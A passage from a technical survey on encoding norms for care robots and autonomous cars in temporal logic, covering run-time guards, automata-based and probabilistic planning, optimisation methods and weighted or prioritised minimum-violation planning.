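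Hand-written memory can also enforce norms that LTL cannot express. A flag that flips at each delivery is enough for the norm about cleaning the tray. A stored number can enforce "Never give more reminders than the patient has missed doses", which no fixed number of bits can check if the counts may grow without limit.

### A short gap after another car cuts in

German traffic law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the car ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) classifies several earlier formalisations of the safe distance as plain numerical inequalities. An inequality between the present gap and the safe distance for the present speeds is a static rule, so it does not distinguish a driver who has been tailgating for ten minutes from one who has just lost a safe gap because another car cut in.

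Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, add the missing history. They write the rule in metric temporal logic and apply it to each other vehicle separately. With shorter names for their predicates, and times in seconds, it is:

G ((*ahead* ∧ ¬O[0,3] (*cutin* ∧ Y ¬*cutin*)) → *safegap*)

Here *ahead* means the other vehicle is in front in the same lane. Cutting in takes time, so *cutin* is true for a while, and *cutin* ∧ Y ¬*cutin* is true only at the moment the manoeuvre starts. The rule thus excuses a short gap for three seconds from that moment, but only to the vehicle that cut in.

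The safe distance depends on both vehicles' speeds, how hard each can brake and the reaction time of the driver behind. With the values Maierhofer and colleagues chose, it is v²/20 − w²/21 + 0.3v metres, where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles in metres per second. If both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres.

Because the formula looks back, it requires a safe gap at every moment once three seconds have passed since a cut-in. A forward-looking rule that the driver must reach a safe gap within three seconds of a cut-in would be satisfied by a single safe instant. However, the backward-looking rule requires nothing during those three seconds, so a driver who accelerates towards the other car in that time does not break it.

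Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from a drone survey of German motorways. Only 62.92 per cent followed the distance rule, and 36.56 per cent followed all the rules tested. The assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer better than a person. A reaction time of one second would increase the safe distance in the example to 32 metres, so the share of compliant drivers could not rise.

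The test shows that a program can apply the rule to real traffic, but not that three seconds, a limit the user sets, is the right one. The recordings are only several seconds long. If one begins just after a car has cut in, the cut-in is missing from the data and the formula classifies the driver behind as tailgating, so some of the drivers who failed may have had a valid excuse.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extends this approach to intersections. *SanDRA* (2025) uses an LTLf version of the distance rule to check driving decisions made by a language model.

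### Blocking an act before it happens

A monitor can report that a robot has entered without knocking, but a guard can prevent the robot from doing so. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) define a guard as a function from the history so far to the set of states that may come next. They write guards in LTL with past operators. For the knocking norm, the guard rules out *enter* whenever the monitor's bit would be 0.

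A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it rules out every course of events that breaks the norm and none that keeps it. It must also always leave at least one next state open. A record of the past may not be enough to do this. Suppose the robot has an uninterruptible medication routine that ends with a spoken reminder after three minutes. If the last reminder came at 14:00, the robot may not start the routine at 14:55, because the next reminder would come too soon, at 14:58. If the guard waited until 14:58 to intervene, no permitted next state would remain, so it must look three minutes ahead and block the start.

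Alechina and colleagues show that guards with enough lookahead can perfectly enforce every safety norm. For some norms, though, the lookahead must be as long as the longest path through the model that never repeats a state. In a model with 32,000 states, that could be almost 32,000 steps.

No guard can perfectly enforce an obligation that has no deadline. If the guard always lets the robot put off a delivery by one more step, the robot can put it off forever. If the guard forces a delivery at some point, it rules out later deliveries that would also have fulfilled the obligation.

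A guard also prevents the robot from breaking a norm when there is a good reason to break it. If a patient sends the robot away in the morning and falls in the afternoon, a guard for the third norm in the table keeps the robot out until midnight, unless the designer has written an exception for falls.

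## Planning so that every norm is kept

A guard can stop a robot from entering without knocking, but the robot needs a plan to get the medicine to the bedside. Its planner needs the norms in a form that a program can search, usually an automaton, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them.

### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose the medicine norm has a limit of only three steps, so the formula is G (*request* → F[0,3] *deliver*). Its automaton reads the trace one entry at a time. It starts in the state "fulfilled", which means no request is waiting, and each row of the table shows where it goes next.

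| Present state | Entry with *deliver* | Entry with *request* only | Entry with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 3 left | Fulfilled |
| 3 left | Fulfilled | 2 left | 2 left |
| 2 left | Fulfilled | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | Fulfilled | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the trace {request}, { }, {deliver}, the automaton moves to "3 left", then to "2 left" and back to "fulfilled". On {request}, { }, { }, { }, {deliver}, it reaches "violated" at the fourth entry and stays there despite the late delivery. A second request during the wait changes nothing, because one delivery satisfies both requests.

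Programs can translate any LTL formula in this way. Tumova and colleagues describe the standard result, a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading the trace. For the medicine norm, every state except "violated" is accepting. The number of states can be exponential in the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller.

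If every action has a predictable result, the planner combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves. It then searches for a path into a loop that passes through an accepting state. The robot follows the path once, then repeats the loop forever. If the search finds no such path, no plan on that map keeps the norm.

### Planning when actions can fail

Hospital corridors are less predictable than this. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) models the robot as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state has a label listing the propositions true in it.

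Suppose the robot is in the pharmacy with the medicine in its tray. The main corridor is crowded, so a robot that tries it reaches the bedside in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays in the pharmacy. The back corridor always takes two steps. The robot hands over the medicine as soon as it arrives.

The state "in the pharmacy" does not include the time remaining, so the planner forms the product, which pairs every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton. If an action u takes the robot from s to s′ with probability P(s, u, s′), it takes the pair (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q when it reads the label of s′. The pharmacy becomes five states, and the three with a request waiting require different decisions. The table gives the probability of an on-time delivery for each first move if the robot acts optimally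 afterwards.

| State in the product | Main corridor | Back corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, 3 left | 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Pharmacy, 2 left | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 1 |
| Pharmacy, 1 left | 0.6 | 0 |

With three steps left, the robot can safely try the main corridor, because it still has time for the back corridor if that fails. With two left, it should take the back corridor, and with one left, only the main corridor offers any chance. No rule that picks a corridor from the robot's location alone is right in all three cases.

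A planner computes such values for the whole product at once. Let x(p) be the best achievable chance of reaching the states the robot wants to reach, starting from a state p of the product. For every action u, x(p) must be at least the sum of P(p, u, t) · x(t) over the next states t. Ding and colleagues fix x at 1 for the wanted states and at 0 for states from which the robot can never reach them. They then find the smallest values of x that satisfy all these inequalities by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently.

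The table covers a single request, but the norm applies to every request the robot will receive. To deal with endless traces, Ding and colleagues look for accepting end components. An end component is a set of states in the product where the robot, by keeping to certain actions, can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if a robot that keeps visiting all its states satisfies the formula. For the medicine norm, one example is a routine of charging, fetching and delivering in which the robot is never too far away when a request arrives. The best chance of satisfying the formula equals the best chance of reaching an accepting end component.

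In the case study, a robot patrols a building. It collects a task at one place, goes to one of two regions to observe an event, and may not collect another task until it has seen the event. The MDP has 15 states and the automaton has 52, so the product has 780. A laptop took about 7 seconds to find a plan that succeeds with probability 1.

That certainty depends on there being no deadline. In one of the regions the robot sees the event on only 80 per cent of its visits, so it may have to go back several times. If it had to see the event within two visits, it would succeed in 96 per cent of tasks, and its chance of never failing over an endless series of them would be zero. The chance is also zero for a care robot that delivers on time in 99 per cent of cases. A ward can avoid this problem by planning for one shift at a time. If a shift has 20 independent requests, the robot has about an 82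 per cent chance of making every delivery on time.

When several plans keep every norm with probability 1, the robot can choose among them by cost. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) give an algorithm for this in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, but it finds the lowest-cost plan only under restrictions they call heavy.

### How deadlines enlarge the problem

With a limit of 30 steps, the automaton for the medicine norm has 30 waiting states plus "fulfilled" and "violated", so it enlarges the problem 32-fold, just as a counter does. The automaton for the quiet norm has 62 states. On a ward with 1,000 situations, the product for both norms has almost 2 million states. Each additional patient with a separate medicine norm multiplies the total by 32. The medicine norms for five patients produce more than 33 million combinations of memory states, not counting the robot's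 position.

Many combinations of memory states never occur. If the patient makes no new request until the robot has dealt with the last one, the nurse norm needs 37 memory states, which gives 1,184 pairs when combined with those of the medicine norm. Only 68 of these pairs can occur, because both timers start at the request and advance together. A program that builds the product outwards from the starting state never creates the others. This helps little when the norms have unrelated triggers, such as requests from different patients.

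Longer time steps save more memory. With five-minute steps, the medicine norm needs 8 memory states and the quiet norm 14, so the two together have 112 combinations instead of 1,984. Rounding can then make a late delivery appear to be on time, but the designer can prevent this by setting the limit at five steps instead of six, because two events five steps apart are always less than 30 minutes apart. With this limit, the planner may reject a plan that delivers on time but between minutes 25 and 30.

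Another way is to track the time with a clock. A timed automaton for the medicine norm needs only the states "fulfilled", "waiting" and "violated". Its clock starts at the request, and "waiting" becomes "violated" when the clock passes 30. The planner then treats ranges of clock values together. For example, a robot ten minutes from the bedside can still deliver on time at any clock value up to 20, so the planner does not need 21 separate states to establish this.

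### Behaviour trees with deadlines

*Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dong, Huang and Han, 2026) uses clocks to build behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of checks and actions that a robot runs repeatedly, and each part reports success, failure or "still running". Engineers like these trees because they are easy to read and change, but they mostly write them by hand, with no proof that the robot will meet its deadlines.

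The program of Dong and colleagues accepts five kinds of STL formula. One has the form of the medicine norm, a response within a time window. Another, F[0,a] G[0,b] after a trigger, has the form of the quiet norm with two minutes' grace to stop the vacuum cleaner. Before the robot starts, the program computes a winning set, the combinations of location, timers and flags from which the robot can still satisfy every formula. Among other things, it tests whether the shortest journey to each target fits into the time remaining. While the robot runs, the tree permits only moves and pauses that keep the robot inside the winning set.

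Each timer stops counting just after its deadline, so the number of combinations is finite. The worst case still grows quickly, because each formula multiplies the bound by twice the longest deadline. In simulations with two to eight formulas, the winning set was far smaller than this bound, with about 620 members on average.

Computing a tree took 1.78 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid and 25.02 seconds on a 35-by-35 grid. In most groups of tests, at least 99 per cent of runs satisfied every formula, but 86 per cent did when deadlines were only a tenth longer than the shortest route. The proof of correctness assumes that the robot can satisfy every formula from where it starts.

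Dong and colleagues also flew a quadrotor in a 4-by-8-metre room under six timed specifications. One required it to reach a valve within 35 seconds of a gas alarm and stay there for 10 seconds. A disturbance pushed it away while it was holding its position, and the tree brought it back in time to complete an unbroken 10 seconds. The 192-second flight satisfied all six specifications. However, this was a single flight with time windows of under two minutes, and those conditions are quite different from a half-hour deadline on a busy ward.

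### Planning as optimisation

A planner can work directly with a robot's continuous position and speed instead of dividing the ward into cells. It treats the position at each time step as an unknown, writes the robot's physical limits as equations and inequalities, and searches for values that satisfy both these constraints and the STL formula.

The difficulty lies in "eventually". If the robot must come within a metre of the bed at some minute from 0 to 30, the planner has to choose the minute. Tumova and colleagues describe the usual method, which represents the choice by binary variables, each equal to 0 or 1. In a simplified form, the constraints for the medicine norm are:

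- 1 − distance(t) ≥ −M (1 − δ(t)) for each minute t from 0 to 30
- δ(0) + δ(1) + … + δ(30) ≥ 1

M is a very large number. The first constraint requires the robot to be within a metre of the bed at minute t if δ(t) is 1, and is true wherever the robot is if δ(t) is 0. The second constraint requires δ(t) to be 1 for at least one minute. The problem is a mixed-integer program because it has both binary and continuous variables.

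The condition in an "always" formula must hold at every step, so the planner doesn't have to choose when to satisfy it. But the condition itself may involve a choice. For example, to stay out of a rectangular area, the robot must be to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind, and the planner has to choose a side at every step.

These choices make planning over long horizons slow. The medicine norm needs 31 binary variables with one-minute steps and 1,801 with one-second steps. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, although good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them. Longer steps reduce that number, but a robot may then be clear of an obstacle at two successive steps and pass through it in between, as Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets*.

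Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, reduced the number of binary variables without changing the time steps. They numbered the alternatives in binary, so a choice among 31 minutes takes five variables instead of 31. In their simulations, this was much faster for long and complex specifications.

A plan made at 14:00 may be useless at 14:10 if a trolley blocks the corridor. In model predictive control, the robot therefore carries out only the first step of its plan, measures where it is and plans again. Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, concluded that the computation required by the binary variables restricted this method to small systems if the robot had to plan in real time.

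When replanning, the planner must also remember how much time has passed since each request. Ten minutes after a request, it must replace F[0,30] (deliver within 30 minutes) with F[0,20]. If it restarted the half hour every time it replanned, the robot could put off the delivery forever while always having a valid plan.

### Faster planners

Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replaced mixed-integer programming with a solver that handles "and", "or" and "not" directly. They planned for simulated teams of robots that travel between regions, with tasks such as having a camera in a blue region for three time units in every ten. Their method took 50 to 96 per cent less time than SCIP, an open-source mixed-integer solver, with the largest reductions on long horizons with few robots. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer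 solver, was still faster, so the quality of the solver can matter more than how well the method suits the problem.

Chen and colleagues avoid fixed time steps. They divide the free space into convex regions, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the region. They pair these regions with the states of a timed automaton and search for a short route through the pairs, which yields a smooth curve for the robot to follow. The planner still has to choose which regions to pass through, but it no longer makes a choice for every second. They applied the method to a simulated humanoid with 30 degrees of freedom and to a real robot arm.

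These methods need a mathematical model of how the robot moves. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (Juvvi, Kurne and colleagues, 2025) starts without one. The robot learns simple movements, such as driving forward or turning, and the researchers record how far each takes it in a given time. The planner then tries random sequences of these movements and tracks when the robot would arrive.

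In one test, a small wheeled robot had to reach one place between seconds 20 and 25 and another between seconds 45 and 50, while avoiding an obstacle present for the first 30 seconds. Planning took 4.79 seconds on average. A four-legged robot completed a similar task but had to replan on the way, because it moved differently in reality than in simulation. A few seconds of planning hardly matter for a half-hour deadline but are too long if someone steps in front of the robot. Juvvi and colleagues limit their method to surroundings that do not change unexpectedly.

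### Norms that arrive after the robot has started

A robot that moves to another ward may find new norms there. It could build a new automaton and plan again, but this takes time. Even with behaviour trees, where each formula has its own branch, a new norm changes the winning set, so the program has to recompute it.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, propose a method that needs no replanning. They translate each norm into rules about single steps, of the form "if this is true now, do that next". Auxiliary propositions serve as memory where a norm covers several steps. The robot's ordinary program suggests actions, and the robot takes one that complies with all the rules. If none of the suggestions complies, it may take any other action that does, including waiting. If no action complies, it stops.

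A robot that works this way never takes a step that breaks a norm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this weak compliance and argue that it is not enough. In their example, a family requires a care robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, and a physician requires it to hold a device as soon as asked. If both happen at once, the robot stops, and the family and the physician consider both norms broken. Under strong compliance, the robot never has to stop because of such a conflict.

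It has been proved that a robot is strongly compliant exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. Conflicts arise when the norms require an action that is impossible, an action that another norm forbids, or two actions at once. A set of pure prohibitions never causes a conflict, since the robot can wait. The same is true of a set of norms that require one action before another, such as knocking before entering.

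Norms with deadlines are less safe because the robot checks only the next step. A countdown of auxiliary propositions can express the three-step medicine norm, but waiting complies with the rules until the last step, when the robot must make the delivery and may still be at the charger. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues chose not to make the robot look further ahead because that takes more computation, and they acknowledge that it therefore cannot always avoid conflicts. Their language also leaves out "eventually", so it cannot express an obligation without a deadline.

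### When no plan keeps every norm

Looking ahead does not help if the norms are incompatible. If the patient who asked for medicine at 13:55 falls asleep at 14:00, and handing over the medicine makes a noise, no plan from 14:00 onwards keeps both the medicine norm and the quiet norm. A mixed-integer solver reports that the problem has no solution, and a planner that maximises the chance of keeping both norms returns a best chance of zero.

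Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that such a planner can no longer rank plans, since every plan achieves the maximum of zero. The robot could bring the medicine on time with one short beep, or stay silent and message the nurse. The planner would rate both plans the same as leaving the medicine in the pharmacy and vacuuming beside the bed for an hour.

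## Choosing which norm to break, and for how long

When a robot cannot keep all its norms, some ways of breaking them are better than others. Minimum-violation planning scores each plan by the norms it breaks and searches for the plan with the best score. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) attach a reward to each LTL formula and score a plan by the total reward of the formulas it satisfies. Suppose a ward sets a reward of 2 for the medicine norm and 1 for the quiet norm. Bringing the medicine on time with one beep scores 2, staying silent but missing the deadline scores 1, and leaving the medicine in the pharmacy while vacuuming beside the bed scores 0.

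Rewards can also express a strict order of importance. With n formulas, the designer gives the i-th most important one a reward of 2^(n−i), so four formulas get 8, 4, 2 and 1. Since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, keeping the first formula is worth more than keeping the other three together. Tůmová and colleagues build one automaton for all the formulas, attach the rewards to its transitions and search once, whereas testing every subset of the formulas separately might take 2ⁿ searches.

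The robot receives a formula's whole reward if it satisfies the formula and none of it otherwise. A robot that delivers medicine on time and beeps once therefore earns as much as one that delivers it on time and then vacuums for an hour. If the robot misses the deadline, it gains nothing by delivering the medicine late.

### Erasing the steps that break a rule

*Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) defines a finer score for discrete models of robots, and *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extends it to a car that moves continuously. The score for breaking a rule is the smallest number of entries that must be erased from the trace for the rest to comply, multiplied by the rule's weight. If a robot that must stay out of the kitchen spends three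 of its 50 steps there, the score is three times the weight. When the entries have durations, each erased entry adds its duration times the weight.

Reyes Castro and colleagues group the rules into classes. They add up penalties within a class but compare the classes in strict order, so a lower class matters only if all higher ones are tied. The first class forbids the car from driving on the sidewalk, and the second forbids it from crossing a solid centre line. The third contains a rule against driving in the wrong direction, with weight 1, and a rule against crossing a dotted line, with a penalty of 10 per crossing.

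In one simulation, the planner first found a route that scored (0, 2, 48.1), meaning it crossed a solid line twice. With more computing time, it found one that scored (0, 1, 25.17). The second route would have ranked higher even if its last number had been 1,000.

Within a class, the weights determine which norm the car breaks and for how long. Without the dotted-line rule, which is meant to prevent frequent lane changes, the car passed an obstacle in the wrong lane, returned to its own lane and pulled out again for a second obstacle. With the rule, this route would have had a cost of 87.4, so the car stayed in the wrong lane between the obstacles, at a cost of 84.1.

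The planner uses journey time only to choose between routes that score equally on the rules. In another simulation, it chose a long detour scoring (0, 0, 1.6) over a route scoring (0, 0, 28.3). A care robot with this planner would take any detour to avoid one second in a forbidden corridor, unless the deadline for the medicine was also one of the rules. Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart in Singapore, which used the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car.

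### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz apply a similar idea to robots whose actions have uncertain results. Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight. At every step, the robot chooses an action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the current entry of the trace. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its present state and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

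Suspending a norm at step t adds a penalty of 0.99^t times the norm's weight, so later suspensions carry smaller penalties. The planner sums these penalties over all norms and steps and looks for the plan with the lowest expected total. Each norm's automaton must still accept the run once the suspended steps are left out. If the robot never suspends a norm, the total penalty is zero and the robot has kept every norm in the ordinary sense.

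Their example is a simulated vacuum robot in two rooms, with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

A robot with only the cleaning norm cannot comply perfectly, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It vacuums for as long as it can and then suspends the norm while it recharges. If it let the battery run out, it would have to suspend the norm forever.

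The other three scenarios involve a choice between norms:

| Situation | Option | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that dries up in three steps | Wait | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step | 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and a person who may be on the phone | Warn the person and leave the glass forever | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
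| | Vacuum it up | 200 |

Water and glass both damage the robot if it vacuums them up. With water, the robot waits for the puddle to dry and, if the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, goes there to clean. With glass, the person has a 0.125 chance of walking into the room at each step, so even one step of delay carries an expected penalty of 5,001, and the robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

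In the last situation, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8. The expected penalty for interrupting is therefore 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor suspends the cleaning norm forever, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass.

The figure of 200 assumes that "damaged" is true only at the step when the damage occurs. If "damaged" described a lasting condition, the robot would have to suspend the norm at every later step too, and the figure would be 200 × 100 = 20,000.

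### What suspension does to a deadline

The medicine norm with a three-step limit has an automaton that counts down from "3 left". Suppose the robot delivers the medicine seven steps after the request, which is four steps late. If it suspends the norm for four steps before delivery, the countdown pauses for those steps, and the automaton is still at "1 left" when the medicine arrives. Ignoring the discount, the penalty is four times the norm's weight, and each further step of delay adds the weight once more.

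The robot can reduce this otherwise sensible penalty for lateness by suspending the norm at the step when the request occurs. The automaton then never reads the request and stays in "fulfilled", so the robot incurs the weight only once, whether the medicine arrives one step late, four steps late or never. It doesn't have to foresee the delay, because at every step Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot revises all its past choices to keep or suspend the norm in light of what has happened since. The method of Reyes Castro and colleagues has the same loophole, because erasing the request is one way to make the trace comply. If entries have durations and the request is brief, erasing it adds almost no penalty.

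A designer can close the loophole by keeping *request* true until the robot delivers, so that it means "the patient is waiting". In the example, all seven entries before the delivery then contain a request. The automaton can read only three of them without reaching "violated", so the robot has to suspend the norm for the other four.

With a limit of 30 steps and Kasenberg and Scheutz's discount, the penalty for delivering the medicine at step 34 is about 2.9 times the norm's weight, because the robot does best to suspend the last four steps before the delivery. The penalty for never delivering it is about 74 times the weight, so the robot still has a reason to bring the medicine after the deadline.

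The quiet norm has the same problem. If its trigger is the moment when the patient falls asleep, the robot can suspend that one step and vacuum for an hour with no further penalty. If a proposition *quiettime* stays true for the whole hour and the norm is G (*quiettime* → ¬*noise*), each noisy minute adds the norm's weight to the penalty. A single beep and an hour of noise then get very different scores, even though they have the same spatial robustness if they are equally loud.

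Suspension can also lengthen a norm. Suppose the robot keeps the original trigger and suspends the quiet norm at minute 20 for only one minute of noise. The countdown of the quiet hour stops for that minute, so the robot has to stay silent until minute 61. The patient gets the lost minute back, although nobody wrote that extension into the norm.

### The discount and the weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future violations so that an endless violation has a finite penalty, but they call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as one now. A robot that must break either a norm of weight 100 now or a norm of weight 200 in 100 steps will choose the graver violation, because its discounted weight is about 73.

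The effect of the discount depends on the length of a step. With one-minute steps, a violation at the end of an eight-hour shift counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. With one-second steps, a violation's weight falls by almost two thirds in under two minutes. A designer who shortens the steps to measure deadlines more precisely therefore also has to change the discount.

The discount factor, which keeps the sums finite, can reverse a decision even when the norms and the apartment stay the same. If the factor in the phone scenario were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 instead of 100, and the total with the interruption would be 203.98. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself.

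Kasenberg and Scheutz consider two alternatives. The robot could plan for a limited number of steps, but it would ignore anything that happens afterwards. It could also minimise the average penalty per step over an endless run, but a temporary violation would then not matter, because its share of the average shrinks to zero. I think the first alternative is better for a robot that works in shifts. All violations during the shift can count equally, and the designer can add a penalty for leaving a patient without medicine when the shift ends.

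The designer also has to choose the weights, and the four scenarios are a weak test of them. Doubling the weight of the cleaning norm would raise the phone plan's penalty to 203.96, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. But the weight for injuries could fall from 40,000 to 50 without changing the decision in the scenario where no warning is possible. Leaving the glass forever would still carry a penalty of about 325 for expected injuries alone, which is more than 200. Learning methods can also find weights, but they need a standard for judging the resulting behaviour.

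Choosing by expected cost also assumes an attitude to risk. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses weights too, for example to let a specific norm override a general one, but compares options by their worst case. In one example, moving right might break a norm of weight 2, and not moving right certainly breaks a norm of weight 1, so the agent doesn't move right. An agent minimizing expected cost would move right whenever the chance of breaking the weight-2 norm was below one half.

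The time and memory needed to compute a plan grow exponentially with the number of norms, because the planner combines all their automata and considers every combination of keeping and suspending them. Four norms have 16 such combinations at each step, and the 39 rules of the home care robot ALMI would have about 550 billion. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could consider only the norms likely to be relevant, but they leave this to future work. They also assume that the robot knows the probability of every result of its actions.

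### When small violations add up

Suppose a robot with a squeaking wheel must cross a room of sleeping patients to deliver a heart drug. The penalty is 100 for missing the delivery and 10 for each sleeper disturbed. With nine sleepers, the noise penalty is 90, so the robot delivers the drug. With eleven, it is 110, so the robot leaves the drug in the pharmacy. If delivering the drug has strict priority, the robot delivers it no matter how many people are asleep.

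Few nurses would want a robot to withhold a heart drug because the room was full. But strict priority is just as strange if the robot measures lateness precisely. After missing the deadline, it would wake fifty patients to deliver the drug one second sooner.

Large enough weights can also produce strict priority, so the two methods differ less than they seem to. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, breaking the three lesser norms forever carries a total penalty of at most 100 × (1 + 5 + 200) = 20,600. This is less than the penalty for one certain injury now, so no amount of dirt, interruption or damage can outweigh that injury. But the penalty for an injury 100 steps away is discounted to about 14,600, which violations of the lesser norms can outweigh.

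In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) apply strict priority to self-driving cars. They argue that good weights vary greatly between traffic situations, that people easily misinterpret weights, and that rules measured in different units often need rescaling first. They also recognise that tiny differences can cause problems under strict priority. If two plans break a pair of rules by (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), a planner using strict priority chooses the first plan, although it is only 0.001 better on the first rule and far worse on the second.

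Their solution is to sort violations into bands and treat all violations in the same band as equal. In their main example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The most important rule is to avoid a collision, with bands 0 and 1. Next comes making progress, with bands 0 to 6, and then staying in the lane, with bands 0 to 3. The planner writes the three band numbers one after another in binary, which is the same as computing

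32 × *collision* + 4 × *progress* + *lane*.

The two lower rules can add at most 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, so they cannot outweigh a collision. Overtaking and returning to the lane has bands (0, 1, 1) and scores 5. Staying in the lane and making little progress has bands (0, 5, 0) and scores 20. A plan that hits the vehicle has bands (1, 4, 0) and scores 48.

This is a weighted sum, like the rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Small violations cannot add up to a grave one because each rule has a highest band. In the room of sleepers, the designer could write one rule about keeping quiet for the whole room, with a highest band for "more than five people disturbed". If each sleeper had a separate rule, every new patient would require larger weights for the higher-priority rules.

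Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with the usual method for strict priority, which first minimises violations of the top rule, then minimises violations of the second without increasing violations of the first, and so on. Using a single score, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average, while the usual method took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. Where both succeeded, their plans were almost equally good.

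The experiments did not compare strict priority with a sum using hand-chosen weights, so they show that strict priority can be fast, but not that it leads to better driving. The planner planned only three seconds ahead, which is far too short for a half-hour deadline.

A designer also has to choose the number at which each band begins, and wide bands can change the order of two plans. In a test with eight rules and five bands of violation for each, the planner broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to keep the third. More bands reduced such errors, but very narrow bands would again make the planner sensitive to tiny differences.

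### Combining the two methods

Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object that a fixed order does not allow trade-offs that depend on the situation. They divide the rules into those the robot may never break and those it may relax. If no plan satisfies every rule, their planner finds the smallest total relaxation of the second kind that makes a plan possible. Among plans that need about this much relaxation, it then compares consequences, such as the risk of a collision with each road user, and keeps the plans that no other plan beats on every count.

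This avoids ranking the negotiable rules. But the total adds up shortfalls in robustness, which depend on the units of measurement, so the choice of units implicitly weights the rules.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule a weight and a priority level. The robot may trade off rules on the same level, but no benefit on a lower level can justify a violation on a higher one. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring home glasses and a watch but can afford only one. The rule against stealing is on a higher level, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

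Their cost counts the objects involved in a violation instead of the steps it lasts, so stealing two things counts as twice as bad as stealing one, however long the theft takes. For the medicine norm, a ward could count the patients who receive their medicine late, but that count would not distinguish a one-minute delay from an hour-long one.

A designer may also be unable to say which of two rules matters more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) scores how badly a plan breaks each rule and lets the designer leave some pairs of rules unranked. The planner may then end up with several plans and no reason to prefer any of them.

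Strict priority becomes harder to define when the robot cannot be sure what will happen. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, rank the possible outcomes and minimise the expected score. Suppose the ward's first concern is delivery within 30 minutes or, failing that, within 60. Its second concern is silence or, failing that, a single beep. The four acceptable outcomes then have these scores:

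| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes, silent | 0.2 |
| Within 30 minutes, one beep | 0.4 |
| Within 60 minutes, silent | 0.6 |
| Within 60 minutes, one beep | 0.8 |

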